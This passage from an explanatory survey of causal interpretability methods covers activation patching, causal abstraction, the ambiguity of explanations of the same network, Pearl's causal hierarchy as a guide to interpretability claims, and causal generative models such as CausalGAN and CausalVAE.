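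Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make that comparison general by proving that if an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the toy network because it is linear. Patching all three units raises the output by 4. The third unit contributes 4, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes another 4, and the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, contributes −4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest of the activation has the opposite effect on the output.

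On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in the activation and patches only along it, typically scores two to three times as high as patching the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. They recommend patching the whole activation at the same place as a reference, since that involves no training. However, the whole-activation effect can also be near zero when two real contributions cancel each other.

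Most of the directions researchers have added to image and music models are average differences, probe weights or sparse autoencoder features. Researchers fit these to the activations rather than to the effect of the intervention, so this cause of inflated effects is absent. Adding a large multiple of any direction can still take the model off-distribution.

### When several explanations pass the same test

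Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues set out in the paper of that name, tests whether patching has the specific effect a hypothesis predicts, not just a large one. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, specifies which activations stand for each variable, and works out from the algorithm what should happen when those activations come from another run. For example, the hypothesis might be that one group of a decoder's activations holds a heart's position and another its size. If the recipient run shows a small heart on the left and the donor run a large heart on the right, patching the position group should give a small heart on the right. If the heart also grows, or moves only halfway, the hypothesis has failed even though the picture changed a lot.

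The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such patches for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Applying it to pictures requires measuring the relevant properties in the output, which is easy for the position and size of a heart but difficult for painting style.

More than one explanation of the same network can pass this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The team tried just two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations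 of both in the same network, each in several places.

They also worked in the other direction, first listing all the subnetworks that compute XOR without error and then looking for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found many such subnetworks, and a single subnetwork allowed several consistent interpretations. A more flexible test would make this ambiguity worse. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues, who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping from activations to variables can align almost any algorithm with a network.

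Such ambiguity may be unusually easy to find in a network with six hidden neurons. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a mixed condition. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

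The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the models copy them in different ways. Circuits from one frequency band also worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. Their tests could have missed very small effects, or differences between features inside a component.

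The two studies point to different kinds of ambiguity. Incompatible algorithms fit the same behaviour in the XOR network, while different lists of connections seem to describe the same computation in the Pythia models. The second kind matters less to someone who wants to know what a model does, but it undermines any claim to have found the only set of components responsible. The search for memorization neurons in Stable Diffusion has this weakness because the order of the search can determine which neurons it returns.

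Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation must be unique. One can instead require only that it predict the model's behaviour or allow someone to change it. This may be enough for removing an unwanted object from pictures, but it is not enough if two explanations that agree on the tested pictures disagree about new ones.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose stating each claim so that its evidence can support it. They use Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains the rule behind the hierarchy: evidence from one level can answer questions at that level or below, but not above it. For a generator that draws trees, the levels are:

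1. Association: the activations of some units predict whether the picture contains a tree.
2. Intervention: switching these units off reduces the number of tree pixels, on average, over the scenes tested.
3. Counterfactual: in this particular picture, the tree would have been missing if these units had been off.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They analysed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. For instance, researchers might patch a component and then write that it "encodes" a concept. The figure depends on how one interprets such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues accept that some may just be the field's customary wording.

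In their analysis, patching shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the output on average. They class the claim that a component is necessary for a particular output as counterfactual, and therefore beyond what patching can establish. This seems too strict for a question about the network itself, because an experimenter can rerun the network without the component, using the same input and random noise, and see what happens. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out how a portrait would have looked if the person were older, an experimenter needs to know which activations represent age and which properties should stay fixed, and cannot learn that by rerunning the network.

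Nanda and others take a more pragmatic view and judge a method by whether it succeeds on a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the first and fail the second. They point to steering vectors and edits to language models that worked in tests but failed on reworded or unfamiliar inputs. DiffQuickFix failed in a similar way on the prompt "Starry Night painting". A pragmatic test that included such prompts would have revealed the problem, so both views depend on testing cases where rival explanations predict different results.

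### A cause in the model and a cause in the world

If changing a latent variable changes the beard in a generated portrait, that variable is a cause of the beard in the picture. This effect is not evidence about why real people have beards. Disentanglement scores can blur the difference because people call the factors behind a dataset its causes. That is accurate for the pictures of hearts, which a program drew using position and size as inputs, but no such program produced the photographs.

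The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues concerned factors that are independent. If the factors influence one another, there is a further unknown, the direction of that influence. Consider pictures of a lamp and the shadow of a post, with both positions scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the first model, the lamp determines the shadow:

shadow = 0.8 · lamp + 0.6 · noise

In the second, the shadow determines the lamp:

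lamp = 0.8 · shadow + 0.6 · noise

If the independent causes are normally distributed, both models produce the same combinations of lamp and shadow with the same frequency. They differ only under intervention. Moving the lamp to position 2 moves the shadow to 1.6 on average in the first model and leaves it at 0 on average in the second. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures could reproduce those pictures perfectly with either arrangement.

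An ordinary variational autoencoder might have neither. One latent variable could move the lamp without its shadow, and another could move only the shadow. Both effects would be real properties of the decoder, and patching could measure them precisely, but the first would contradict physics. This error would be more likely in a better-disentangled model, because its training favours independent latent variables.

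Some generative models have a built-in causal graph. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) explains that intervening on one variable in such a model changes only that variable and its descendants, which are the variables that depend on it directly or indirectly. For example, if the position of a shadow depends on the position of a lamp, moving the shadow does not move the lamp.

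CausalGAN, which Kocaoglu and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a causal graph that the researcher supplies. One part of the model generates labels, such as sex and moustache, in the order given by the graph, and another draws a face from the labels. Selecting generated faces with moustaches gives almost only men, because sex influences moustaches in the graph. Setting the moustache label by intervention removes that influence, so the model also draws women with moustaches. The result is correct only if the graph is correct, the labels cover the relevant properties, and no unlabelled common cause connects them.

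CausalVAE, from Yang and colleagues in 2020, learns the arrows during training. It first computes independent noise variables ε and turns them into related latent variables z through

z = Aᵀz + ε

where the entries of the matrix A give the strength of each arrow. Labels on the training images tie each latent variable to a known property. The labels do not by themselves show which way an arrow points. As the lamp and the shadow illustrate, the same data can fit both directions, so the direction has to come from assumptions about the equations and the noise, from prior knowledge, or from experiments.

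An experimenter can patch such a model to check that it follows its own graph, but checking the graph against the world requires different data, such as photographs taken before and after someone moves the lamp. Joshi and colleagues make a similar, more general point that learning causal variables usually requires observations from several different interventions. If two properties always change together in the data, no analysis of the trained model can show that they are separate.

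The evidence a researcher needs therefore depends on the claim. In the table below, each claim except the last is about the model alone.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Changing this layer changes the picture. | An intervention with the noise held fixed, repeated over many seeds and prompts, and a comparison with random components of the same size |
| Control | This feature adds a beard and leaves the rest of the face alone. | Interventions at several strengths on new images, with separate measures of the intended change and of everything else |
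| Storage | This layer holds the knowledge of how Van Gogh painted. | Removal that also works for prompts that don't name him, failure of the same edit in other layers, and a search for other inputs that bring the style back |
| Mechanism | These components draw the heart by combining its position with its size. | Patches that give the result the explanation predicts, in both directions and along the proposed paths, with near-natural activations and with rival explanations tested on cases where they disagree |
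| True factor | This latent variable corresponds to a cause in the world. | Known factors, experiments in the world, or a justified causal graph, and a match between the effects of interventions in the model and in the world |
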